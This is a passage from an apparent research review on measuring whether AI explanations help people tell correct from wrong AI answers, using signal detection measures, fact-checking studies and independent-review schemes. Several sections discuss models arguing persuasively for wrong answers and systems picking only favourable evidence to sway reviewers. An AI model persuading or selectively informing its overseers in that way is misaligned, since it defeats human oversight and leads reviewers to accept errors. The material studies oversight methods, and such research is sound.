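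Few experiments go to this trouble. Most report final accuracy, which depends on how often the AI is right, how good the person is unaided, how willing the person is to defer, and how well the person tells right advice from wrong. Deference alone can raise it, as explanation A did. Schoeffer and colleagues give the expected result for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong at all:

final accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

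Here A is the share of recommendations the person follows and p is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time, following 90% of its recommendations instead of half raises final accuracy from 50% to 66%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same change raises final accuracy from 50% to 82%.

Lai and Tan's experiment comes close to a pure test of this. Some people saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted, while others saw words highlighted at random. In the 2025 reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, the real highlights raised accuracy by 10 points and the random ones by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights contain no information about a review. But Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) note in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that people followed the AI's advice more often when they saw highlights.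 The advice was much better than their own guesses, so following it more often raised their accuracy. Deference probably accounts for most of the benefit of the real highlights too.

In their own pilot study, Jakubik and colleagues asked 121 people whether to lend money to various applicants. Some participants saw the profit or loss the AI predicted for each choice, the kind of explanation a decision theorist might design. Those participants tended to follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong, and to be worse at telling good recommendations from bad.

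A score labeled "appropriate reliance" can rise for the same reason. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised it by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as people getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

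In small experiments, people can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on 7 of 10 decisions, someone who follows 7 of its recommendations at random and overrides the other 3 has an 18% chance of doing better than the AI.

### Is deference a mistake?

Defenders of this view can reply that deferring to a better adviser is reasonable. Schemmer and colleagues recount an older argument that a person who is right 50% of the time should always follow a machine that is right 99% of the time. If people can't detect the machine's errors, overriding it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. The people who saw random highlights did get more answers right, and a patient with a correct diagnosis has no reason to care whether the doctor understood the AI or merely trusted it.

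This is correct, and it means that accepting an AI's error isn't always a failure of judgment. But it is a weak argument for explanations. If the aim is for people to defer to the AI, telling them how accurate it is may achieve that more simply. In Lai and Tan's experiment, telling people the AI's accuracy helped them more than the highlights did, and Guo and colleagues' 2024 analysis suggests that it also helped them choose when to follow the AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the more radical possibility that an AI that outperforms people should work alone.

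Often the AI can't be left to decide alone, because the law requires a human decision or because an error would be too serious. A careful account of the decision can reflect how serious each error is by giving different mistakes different scores. Suppose that rejecting a correct drug dose does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does 20. Even with an AI that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who can't tell good doses from bad should then reject them all, because accepting a dose does 2 units of harm on average and rejecting it does 0.9. If the experiment scored only accuracy, the same reviewer would do best by accepting them all. Neither policy is much use to a hospital, which needs someone who can find the bad doses.

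The benefit of deference also depends on the AI staying accurate. If its accuracy falls to 40% on a new kind of case, a person who follows 90% of its advice instead of half will be right 42% of the time instead of 50%. A person who has only learned to defer won't notice the drop.

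## Judging an explanation by how well people tell right from wrong

A reviewer who can tell right answers from wrong ones rejects more answers when the AI gets worse. With the invented explanation B, when the share of correct answers falls from 70% to 40%, the reviewer accepts 49% of answers instead of 67%, and the reviewer's accuracy falls only from 82% to 79%.

The main argument for judging explanations by discrimination gain concerns cases where a person is the last check on a model's answers. Only the answers that person accepts get through, so review makes them more reliable only if it lowers the share that are wrong. A reviewer who accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate leaves that share unchanged, however strict they are. For example, accepting a tenth of the answers at random lets fewer errors through in total, but each accepted answer is as likely to be wrong as it was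 before review. To help, an explanation has to make the reviewer more likely to accept correct answers than wrong ones. An explanation that is faithful to the model or raises final accuracy may still not do this.

### From appropriate reliance to signal detection

Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors have no pattern that a person could recognize, so the person can only choose between always following the AI and never following it. Systematic errors do have a pattern, so someone who knows, for instance, that an AI misreads photographs taken in poor light can decide case by case whether to follow it, and may then do better than either the person or the AI alone.

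Langer and colleagues (2024) argue that human oversight reduces the risks of AI only if people detect errors reliably. They use signal detection theory to separate how well people detect errors from how readily they report them. Features of the task, the system or the person can affect either. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness before measuring how well people detect errors.

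In this account the signal is an error, so catching one is a hit. Chen and colleagues use the same convention in their experiment with restaurant recommendations. Treating correct answers as the signal instead leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so it helps to check which convention each paper uses before comparing their values of c.

Berger and colleagues applied Langer's account to their ten datasets. Four of these included people who saw explanations, in 16 conditions. Overall, these people were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

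A used-car experiment from November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict made the right decision in 61.8% of cases. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation, and were right in 66.9%. But this second group accepted the AI's overall verdict more often both when it was correct (77.4% against 67.8%) and when it was wrong (64.6% against 56.2%). Those rates give a d′ of 0.31 without the separate verdicts and explanations and 0.38 with them, while c falls from −0.31 to −0.56. About four of the five percentage points of extra accuracy came from people accepting the AI's verdicts more readily.

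### How to measure it

Discrimination gain is a simple subtraction, but an experiment has to meet several conditions for the result to mean much.

1. Fix the answers before generating the explanations. If a model writes a new answer along with each type of explanation, the errors may become easier or harder to spot for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Cai and colleagues fixed 84 correct and 96 wrong answers and then attached different explanations to them.
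2. Include enough wrong answers. A set of 100 answers with five errors says a lot about the hit rate and almost nothing about the false-alarm rate.
3. Compare with people who see the AI's answer and no explanation. A group working without the AI can't serve as this baseline, because the answer itself changes what people do.
4. Choose reviewers like those who will do the real job. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave hard engineering-entrance problems to high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problem. They also paid 25 cents for each right judgment, so that participants had a reason to read carefully.
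5. Ask for a graded rating of each answer as well as a decision.
6. Record the time spent. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took 28.9 seconds per case with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored evidence without one. A gain may come from extra attention, or may cost more time than it is worth.
7. Report d′ and c separately.

Cai and colleagues also tested the AI reviewers with generic text that looked like an explanation and, separately, with explanations borrowed from different questions. The generic text moved the criterion only 0.08 toward rejection, while the borrowed explanations moved it 0.95 in the same direction. So the presence of a paragraph alone can't explain why the reviewers accepted answers more readily when they saw real explanations.

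The results also show why the choice of reviewer matters. With plain justifications, the model GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers (38.5% instead of 28.1%) and fewer of the correct ones (16.7% instead of 22.6%). Its d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, while the average over all 14 models barely changed. On another dataset, however, explanations misled Luna too, so a gain in discrimination depends on the set of answers as well as the explanation and the reader.

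The ratings in step 5 give more information than a decision to accept or reject, which yields only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer rates 100 correct and 100 wrong answers as follows:

| Rating | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely correct | 40 | 15 |
| Probably correct | 30 | 25 |
| Probably wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Definitely wrong | 10 | 30 |

If only "definitely correct" counts as acceptance, the hit rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 15%. If "probably correct" also counts, the rates are 70% and 40%, and including the next rating down raises them to 90% and 70%. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate and joining the points gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 0.69. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing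 and 1 for perfect discrimination.

A reviewer who becomes more willing to accept answers moves along the same ROC curve, while one who gets better at telling right from wrong has a higher curve. Unlike d′, the AUC doesn't assume two bell curves of equal width. When that assumption holds, the AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the area to its left. Under this assumption, the invented explanation A, with a d′ of 1.10, has an AUC of 0.78, and B, with a d′ of 1.71, has an AUC of 0.89.

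Researchers can adjust rates of 0% or 100% by adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this correction. With it, a reviewer who accepts all 4 correct answers has a hit rate of 90% instead of 100%. The correction has a large effect on the result when each person judges so few answers.

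### All judgments or only disagreements

Two experiments that both report d′ can measure different things, because some researchers count all judgments and others count only those where the person first disagreed with the AI.

A person who ignores the AI can still seem to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the person gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's, the person's answers match 70% of the AI's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. This gives a d′ of 1.05 over all judgments. Over disagreements alone, d′ is zero because the person never accepts the AI's answer.

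The criterion can even change sign for the same people and decisions, depending on which cases are counted. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people disagreed with the AI in only about a third of cases. Those cases alone gave a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, a strong lean toward rejection. Berger and colleagues assume that people keep an answer the AI agrees with. Under that assumption, people end up with about 82% of the AI's correct answers and 55% of its wrong ones over all cases, which gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −0.5, a clear lean toward acceptance.

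Whether to score all judgments or only those where the person and the AI disagree depends on the question. Measuring how many errors get past the final check requires all judgments, including those where the person and the AI make the same error. Researchers can use disagreements to see whether people change their minds for good reasons, but can identify them directly only if people answer before seeing the AI's answer, which reviewers often can't do. Subtracting the score people get when they see only the answer removes much of the difference between the two methods, since people's own knowledge contributes to their scores both with and without the explanation.

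### The share of accepted answers that are wrong

Palod and colleagues measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. (One minus this share is the precision.) It is what someone who has to act on the accepted answers most wants to know. But it depends on p, the share of the AI's answers that are correct:

false trust = (1 − p) × F / [(1 − p) × F + p × H]

The invented reviewer's false trust changes a great deal with p, even though H and F stay the same:

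| Share of answers correct | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 40% | 23% |
| 70% | 18% | 22% | 11% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 1.5% |

An explanation used with a very accurate AI looks far better than one used with a mediocre AI, because the first AI makes fewer mistakes. Comparing false trust therefore makes sense only within one set of answers, or after adjusting to the same accuracy.

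Even then, false trust falls when people become stricter. If the reviewer with no explanation accepted only 42% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, d′ would still be about 1.1, but false trust in the half-correct batch would fall from 33% to 19%.

### How many judgments it takes

Suppose people accept about 70% of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. With n judgments of correct answers and n of wrong ones, the standard error of d′ is about 1.8/√n. A gain is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 2.6/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly

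n = 52 / gain²

Detecting a gain of 0.6, like explanation B's, takes about 145 judgments of each kind with the explanation and as many without it. Detecting a gain of 0.3 takes about 580, and a gain of 0.2 takes 1,300.

Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each condition, and each person judged four correct and four wrong answers. That gives about 100 judgments of correct answers and 100 of wrong answers per condition, enough to detect a gain of about 0.7.

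The used-car experiment was larger, with 720 judgments of correct verdicts and 240 of wrong ones in each condition. By the same reasoning, its rise of 0.07 in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.27 either way, so the data are consistent with either no gain or a gain of 0.3. Nearly three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the wrong verdicts, which were only a quarter of the set. The researchers' power calculation was for accuracy, which takes fewer judgments to estimate precisely because it also changes when people simply accept more verdicts.

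These figures treat every judgment as independent. Judgments by the same person, or of the same answer, tend to be similar, so an experiment that shows many people a few answers may need more answers as well as more people.

### Unequal costs, artificial errors and missing answers

d′ takes no account of what errors cost. Costs matter a great deal, but they mostly determine where the reviewer should set the criterion. With equally wide curves, the setting that does least harm is

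c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p) × cost of accepting a wrong answer / (p × cost of rejecting a correct one)]

In the drug-dose example, a reviewer with no discrimination has to reject every dose, which does 90 units of harm per 100 doses. With the best criterion, the harm falls to about 71 units at a d′ of 1.10 and about 50 at a d′ of 1.71. Better discrimination lowers the total harm regardless of how much harm each type of error does, provided people adjust their criterion to suit. People may not adjust it, which is another reason to report c.

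A single d′ may not settle which of two explanations is better, because one may work better for strict reviewers and the other for lenient ones. The choice then depends on how bad each kind of error is. A single d′ also counts a fatal dose and a harmless slip as the same kind of error, so serious errors need their own score. When we know how bad each error is, Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss is more informative, because it measures the shortfall in the units of the decision.

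*In Search of Verifiability* objects to judging reliance by outcomes at all, because whether a particular piece of advice turns out right is partly luck. It proposes judging the strategy instead, so that a person relies appropriately if they defer to an AI that they can expect to do better than they would. This is a fairer way to judge a single decision. Over hundreds of answers, though, luck mostly averages out, and under this standard someone who accepts everything from an accurate AI and catches no errors would get full marks.

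The wrong answers in a test may also be unlike real ones. Chen and colleagues used wrong recommendations that each visibly violated exactly one requirement, and they concede that the overseers' near-perfect detection doesn't extend to concealed errors. It is better to use the system's own mistakes, as Palod and colleagues did with wrong answers that the model DeepSeek R1 gave. Such a collection still goes out of date as models improve and stop making the easy mistakes, so any gain has to be measured again for each new system.

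A harder objection to answer is that oversight matters most where nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can use questions whose answers they know and the reviewers don't, as Palod and colleagues did. They can also wait for the answer, as in Berger and colleagues' colonoscopy data, where doctors judged lesions from video and laboratory analysis of the tissue later gave the diagnosis. But both methods depend on the assumption that an explanation that helps students with exam problems would also help experts with problems too hard for them. The choice of test questions can also leave out the hardest cases. Cai and colleagues discarded every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong. This is a sensible way to avoid faulty questions, but it also removes those too hard for a strong model. Where there is no right answer, as in the dilemma about the car and the pedestrians, researchers have to test consistency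 instead of people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When an explanation only signals confidence

An explanation can raise d′ without letting the reader check anything. Suppose a model writes "clearly" when it is sure and "probably" when it isn't. Out of 100 answers, it gets 45 of the 50 it is sure of right, and 25 of the other 50. A reader who doesn't understand the question can still accept every "clearly" and reject every "probably", and would then accept 64% of the correct answers and 17% of the wrong ones. That is a d′ of 1.3, higher than the invented reviewer achieved without an explanation.

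The reader does make better decisions this way, which may satisfy someone who cares only about the decisions. But a number could replace the adverb, and software could apply the cutoff without a reviewer. The reader also misses all five errors the model stated confidently, which most need an independent check. The benefit lasts only while the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. If the model starts writing "clearly" in every explanation, the reader's d′ falls to zero.

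One remedy is to add a second baseline, showing people the answer and the model's stated confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes this comparison for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. Those who also saw its predicted probabilities were warier, agreeing with 55.0% of correct answers and recovering from 35.0% of wrong ones. Explanations written by a language model raised both figures, to 89.2% and 47.5%.

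These explanations had an effect that the probabilities didn't. That counts against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't prove that people checked the arguments. They may just respond better to assurance in prose than to a percentage. People do become more confident when an AI is more certain. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was right, but the AI's certainty had about four times as large an effect by a standard measure. The type of explanation made no difference to their confidence.

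A stronger control removes the link between the signal and correctness. The used-car researchers chose listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its photograph and specification verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore carried no information about correctness, but people who saw that the verdicts agreed still followed the AI more. To do the same for confidence, an experimenter could take, from the 100 answers above, five correct and five wrong answers with high stated confidence, and 25 correct and 25 wrong answers with low stated confidence. A reader who goes by "clearly" would then accept 17% of both the correct and the wrong answers, so d′ would be zero. Any gain that remains must come from something other than the model's stated confidence.

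Experimenters can also ask reviewers what is wrong with the answers they reject, because a reviewer who only follows the model's tone couldn't identify the error. When Chen and colleagues did this, the AI overseer named the requirement that the recommendation violated for 98% of the errors it caught.

To test whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, it would be useful to include some written to defend wrong answers. The same model, given the same instructions, would argue for the correct answer in one version of a question and for a wrong answer in another. Both explanations would sound confident, so readers could tell them apart only by finding a fault in the argument.

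Chen and colleagues ran parts of this test. They used the same templates to write explanations for right and wrong recommendations. When the recommendation was wrong, the most elaborate explanations included a false claim that the requirement it violated had been verified. The overseers weren't fooled, but they had caught 99.3% of the errors without any explanation, which left little room for improvement.

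Cai and colleagues took 70 easy questions and had a model produce a clearly wrong answer to each and argue for it using 41 persuasion techniques. The arguments led AI reviewers to accept wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly on their own. But because this set contained no correct answers, it can't show whether the reviewers got worse at telling right from wrong or became more willing to accept any answer. In the main set, techniques with more persuasive rhetoric were no more misleading than the others (correlation 0.00). At least for these AI reviewers, forceful language seems to matter less than an argument about the particular case.

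If explanations still help people tell right answers from wrong ones when the model defends wrong answers too, readers are probably finding real faults. But the model may give weaker arguments for answers it can identify as wrong, so readers could be judging by tone. This can be checked by blacking out the question and all the checkable details in the explanations. If people can still guess which answers are right, the tone is revealing them.

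If the gain disappears, either the original explanations only signaled confidence or the model avoided the faults that its ordinary explanations would have revealed. The set of answers matched for confidence can help distinguish these two possibilities. If the gain remains in that set but disappears when the model deliberately defends its answers, this suggests that the explanations help people catch ordinary mistakes but would stop helping if a system learned to argue for whatever it had answered.

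## Giving reviewers evidence or independence instead of explanations

Some researchers think better explanations are the wrong goal, because any argument for a particular answer draws reviewers toward that answer, even if the answer is wrong. They think reviewers would do better with evidence that doesn't favor one answer, or with no help from the AI at all.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always says which decision is best, even when unsure, and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what the person is thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against that option and any alternatives, but never gives an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, although most AI decision tools work as Bluster does.

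Miller starts from how people make decisions. A doctor sees symptoms, thinks of illnesses that might cause them and looks for evidence about each. An AI diagnosis changes the task, because the doctor has to work out why the tool gave that diagnosis, and the explanation covers only one illness. The doctor may stop looking if the reasons seem good, and gets no help with the alternatives if they seem weak. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees settled on an idea early, then looked for evidence against it.

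Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". In a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and lets the doctor choose which to look into. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location on the back, color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of color as evidence against. The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma in the same way. Miller recommends this approach for serious decisions that people make rarely enough to have time for it.

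### Evidence on every option

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high sale price. The AI was right about 6 of the 12 houses. For each feature of a house, such as its age, the tool calculated how strongly the feature supported each price band:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this band) / P(feature | the other bands)]

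A positive number supports the band and a negative number counts against it. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence about that prediction. Another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden. A third saw the evidence about all three bands and no prediction. The table shows how often people chose the same band as the AI, with d′ and c calculated from these averages:

| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | d′ | c |
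|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 59% | 54% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evidence on all three bands | 76% | 53% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

People who saw evidence on every option were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and took no longer. Hiding the prediction wasn't enough by itself, since people who saw evidence about only one unnamed band mostly found it hard to interpret and relied on their own knowledge instead. But no group worked without the AI, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people with the evidence did better than they would have alone.

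Benk and Miller did include such a group in their word puzzles. Evidence without a recommendation didn't raise d′, but it left people's criterion close to that of people with no AI. Letting people explore the evidence alongside a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.21, about as much as a recommendation alone did. The recommendation seems to move people toward acceptance, and extra evidence doesn't undo it. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but were no less prone to the shift.

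### Checking facts with search results and quotations

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared evidence with explanations on a task that overseers do in practice. The Google DeepMind researchers had people and an AI judge whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that the company's Gemini model had given to users, and specially trained raters had supplied the correct labels.

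The AI fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, writes its reasoning about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict.

The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Online workers were right 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI got 60.5% right and the majority vote got 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people, and accepting the AI's answers on the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

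The researchers then looked for the best way to help people with the 280 difficult sentences. They ran ten experiments with separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no help and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters, with "better" and "worse" marking statistically significant differences from no help:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
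|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict (two versions) | better | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict only | better | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse | no clear change |
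| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | worse | no clear change |
| Two opposing explanations | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row, given that the AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences.)

Only search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, but much worse when it was wrong. If reaching the same verdict as the AI counts as accepting its answer, d′, which measures how well raters told right answers from wrong, was about 0.85 with no help, 1.17 with quotations and 0.95 with the full explanation and verdict. The criterion, which is lower when raters accept answers more readily, fell from −0.13 with no help to −0.23 with quotations and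 −0.60 with the full explanation. So quotations mostly improved discrimination, while the full explanation mostly made raters more likely to agree with the AI.

Jain and colleagues suggest that an AI's evidence may still be sound when its verdict is wrong. If the AI finds the right web page but misreads it, a person who reads it correctly can still benefit. They note that Si and colleagues had already found that people shown retrieved passages avoided overreliance in ordinary fact-checking. People shown two opposing explanations, one for each verdict, also avoided it, but they did no better than people with no help. That test was weak because the model had no training in arguing both sides and the text was twice as long as in any other version.

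For the final comparison, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

Much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice, though. The 89.3% used judgments from the first round, when the raters were new to the study, while the round with quotations was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round, raters with no help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Sending the difficult sentences to these practiced raters gave 90.3% with no help and 90.5% with quotations, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

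Quotations also gave no significant advantage when the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of people who got at least 80% right (72.4% correct, against 68.9% with no help). People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still accepted its mistakes, despite the bonus. The evidence that explanations with verdicts mislead people is therefore firmer than the evidence that quotations help them. Such explanations misled both experienced and inexperienced raters in at least some versions, while quotations helped inexperienced raters but didn't clearly help experienced ones.

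Sending only uncertain cases to people also leaves the AI's confident errors uncorrected. By the figures above, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and people never reviewed about 125 of them. Some of the researchers have since left Google DeepMind and founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial $11 million grant, to keep developing ways for people and AI to judge AI output together.

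### Explanations when the evidence is already there

An explanation might still help people make sense of evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people. Each person saw eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, and half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation, only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

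| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The d′ values, calculated from the group averages, are almost identical. People liked having the explanations and said they used them, but they were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The explanations did make people less likely to open every document (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without an explanation). Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without them.

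### Judging separately

An AI that gives no verdict can still influence people through the evidence it chooses. Berger and colleagues avoid this with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also judges without advice, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues calculated how this procedure would have performed, rather than running it live, using every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without help. Their ten datasets contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The datasets cover the medical, deepfake, rearrest and hotel-review tasks, as well as news headlines and reviews of beers and books. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points.

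To explain the difference, they used a formula for the accuracy of a person with advice:

accuracy = q × p + q × (1 − p) × (1 − F) + (1 − q) × p × H

Here q is the person's accuracy without help and p is the AI's accuracy. When the AI's advice contradicts the person's own answer, the person adopts it at rate H if it is correct and at rate F if it is wrong. The first term covers cases where both were initially right. The second covers cases where the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one. The formula assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. It also gives the accuracy of the tree if H and F are the rates at which the tie-breaker sides with the AI when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

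People given advice adopted it in 34% of disagreements where it was correct and 20% where it was wrong, a d′ of 0.43. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, a d′ of 0.48, which is hardly any better. The criterion changed far more, from 0.63 for people given advice to −0.31 for tie-breakers.

In 100 average cases, the AI contradicts the first person in about 34, and it is right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People given advice get about 17.5 of the 34 right, and tie-breakers get about 21. But always siding with the AI would also get about 21 right.

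Over all cases, including those where the person and the AI agree, the tree's final answer matches the AI's about 92% of the time when the AI is right and 73% when it is wrong, compared with 82% and 55% for people with advice. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 0.8. On average, the tree improves accuracy in much the same way as the invented explanation A, by accepting more answers from an AI that is usually right, and it catches fewer of the AI's errors than people with advice do. Results varied between datasets, where the AI's accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%. In datasets where people with advice already beat the AI, the tree did better still.

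The comparison with explained advice supports the same conclusion. Explanations had no clear overall effect on people's criterion or discrimination. Across the 16 conditions, most of which included explanations, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three where it was worse involved the fake hotel reviews, where people could do little better than guess. The largest gap among these was six points, in a condition where people had seen the AI's verdict and its accuracy but no explanation.

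The tree also uses more labor than advice. It needed a tie-breaker in 20% of cases with expert colonoscopists and 49% with hotel reviews, so each case took between 1.2 and 1.5 people on average instead of one. But it appears to need less labor than a majority vote of people alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reports 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than such a vote, with up to 10 points more accuracy.

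How well the tree does depends heavily on who breaks the tie. With a tie-breaker from the best third of people, it beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was, but with one from the worst third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff break ties, since they would then see only the disputed cases.

If reviewers work independently and never read the AI's arguments, training on their judgments can't reward a model for arguing persuasively. This is an advantage for overseers that these accuracy figures don't measure. However, the training can still reward answers that look right to unaided reviewers.

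### Time, selection and missing evidence

Reading evidence takes time, as it did in Benk and Miller's experiment. In the Google DeepMind study, every kind of help slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them down the most.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries of a patient's condition, with and without a recommendation, on 35 clinicians. Each clinician saw 12 simulated trauma patients and had limited time to decide whether each one needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. Summaries alone didn't significantly improve decisions (the odds of a correct one were 1.26 times those with no help, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.98). Summaries with a recommendation did significantly better than no help (1.80 times the odds, from 1.21 to 2.70), although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The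 difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant, so this is only weak evidence for adding recommendations.

The recommendations may have done no obvious harm because they appeared at the end of each case, when most clinicians had already chosen an answer. In 71 decisions, the clinician stayed long enough to see a wrong recommendation, and in only two of those did the clinician then switch to a wrong answer. One emergency physician said a conflicting recommendation was useful even if wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A recommendation that arrives after a person has made a judgment may work more like a second opinion than an anchor.

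People may also ignore the evidence, as Miller concedes. Warren and colleagues put the documents inside the task, and 64% of people opened both for every claim. In earlier experiments they cite, which linked to evidence on other sites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on looking up information with chatbots, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still accepted answers without checking or asked the same chatbot to check its own answers.

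Choosing which evidence to show is a harder problem. In the Google DeepMind study, quotations the AI picked helped people, but search results alone did not. The benefit depended on the AI choosing well, and a system that chose only favorable quotations could make a case for a wrong answer without writing any argument. Evidence can also mislead when nobody intends it to. For one house in Le and colleagues' experiment, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the price was high. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants couldn't see where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable.

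Some answers have no separate evidence to show. A reviewer can use a quotation to check whether strawberries contain vitamin C, but can't look up whether a new mathematical proof is valid or a new plan will work. The steps of the proof are the evidence, and a reviewer who sees them is reading an explanation. This is one reason Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, ask whether an explanation lets people verify the answer, instead of giving up on explanations.

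Independent judgment works only when people can do the task. If two people who can only guess work with an AI that is right 87% of the time, the tree's accuracy under the formula is 68.5%, far below the AI's alone. Sending difficult cases to people fails for the same reason once the AI is better than they are at those cases too. A reviewer who could follow a good argument but couldn't have found the answer has nothing to judge by without the argument.

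## Studies of explained predictions and clinical advice

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used the fake hotel reviews for one of the first large experiments on explained predictions. Explanations made people much more accurate, and researchers have argued about why ever since.

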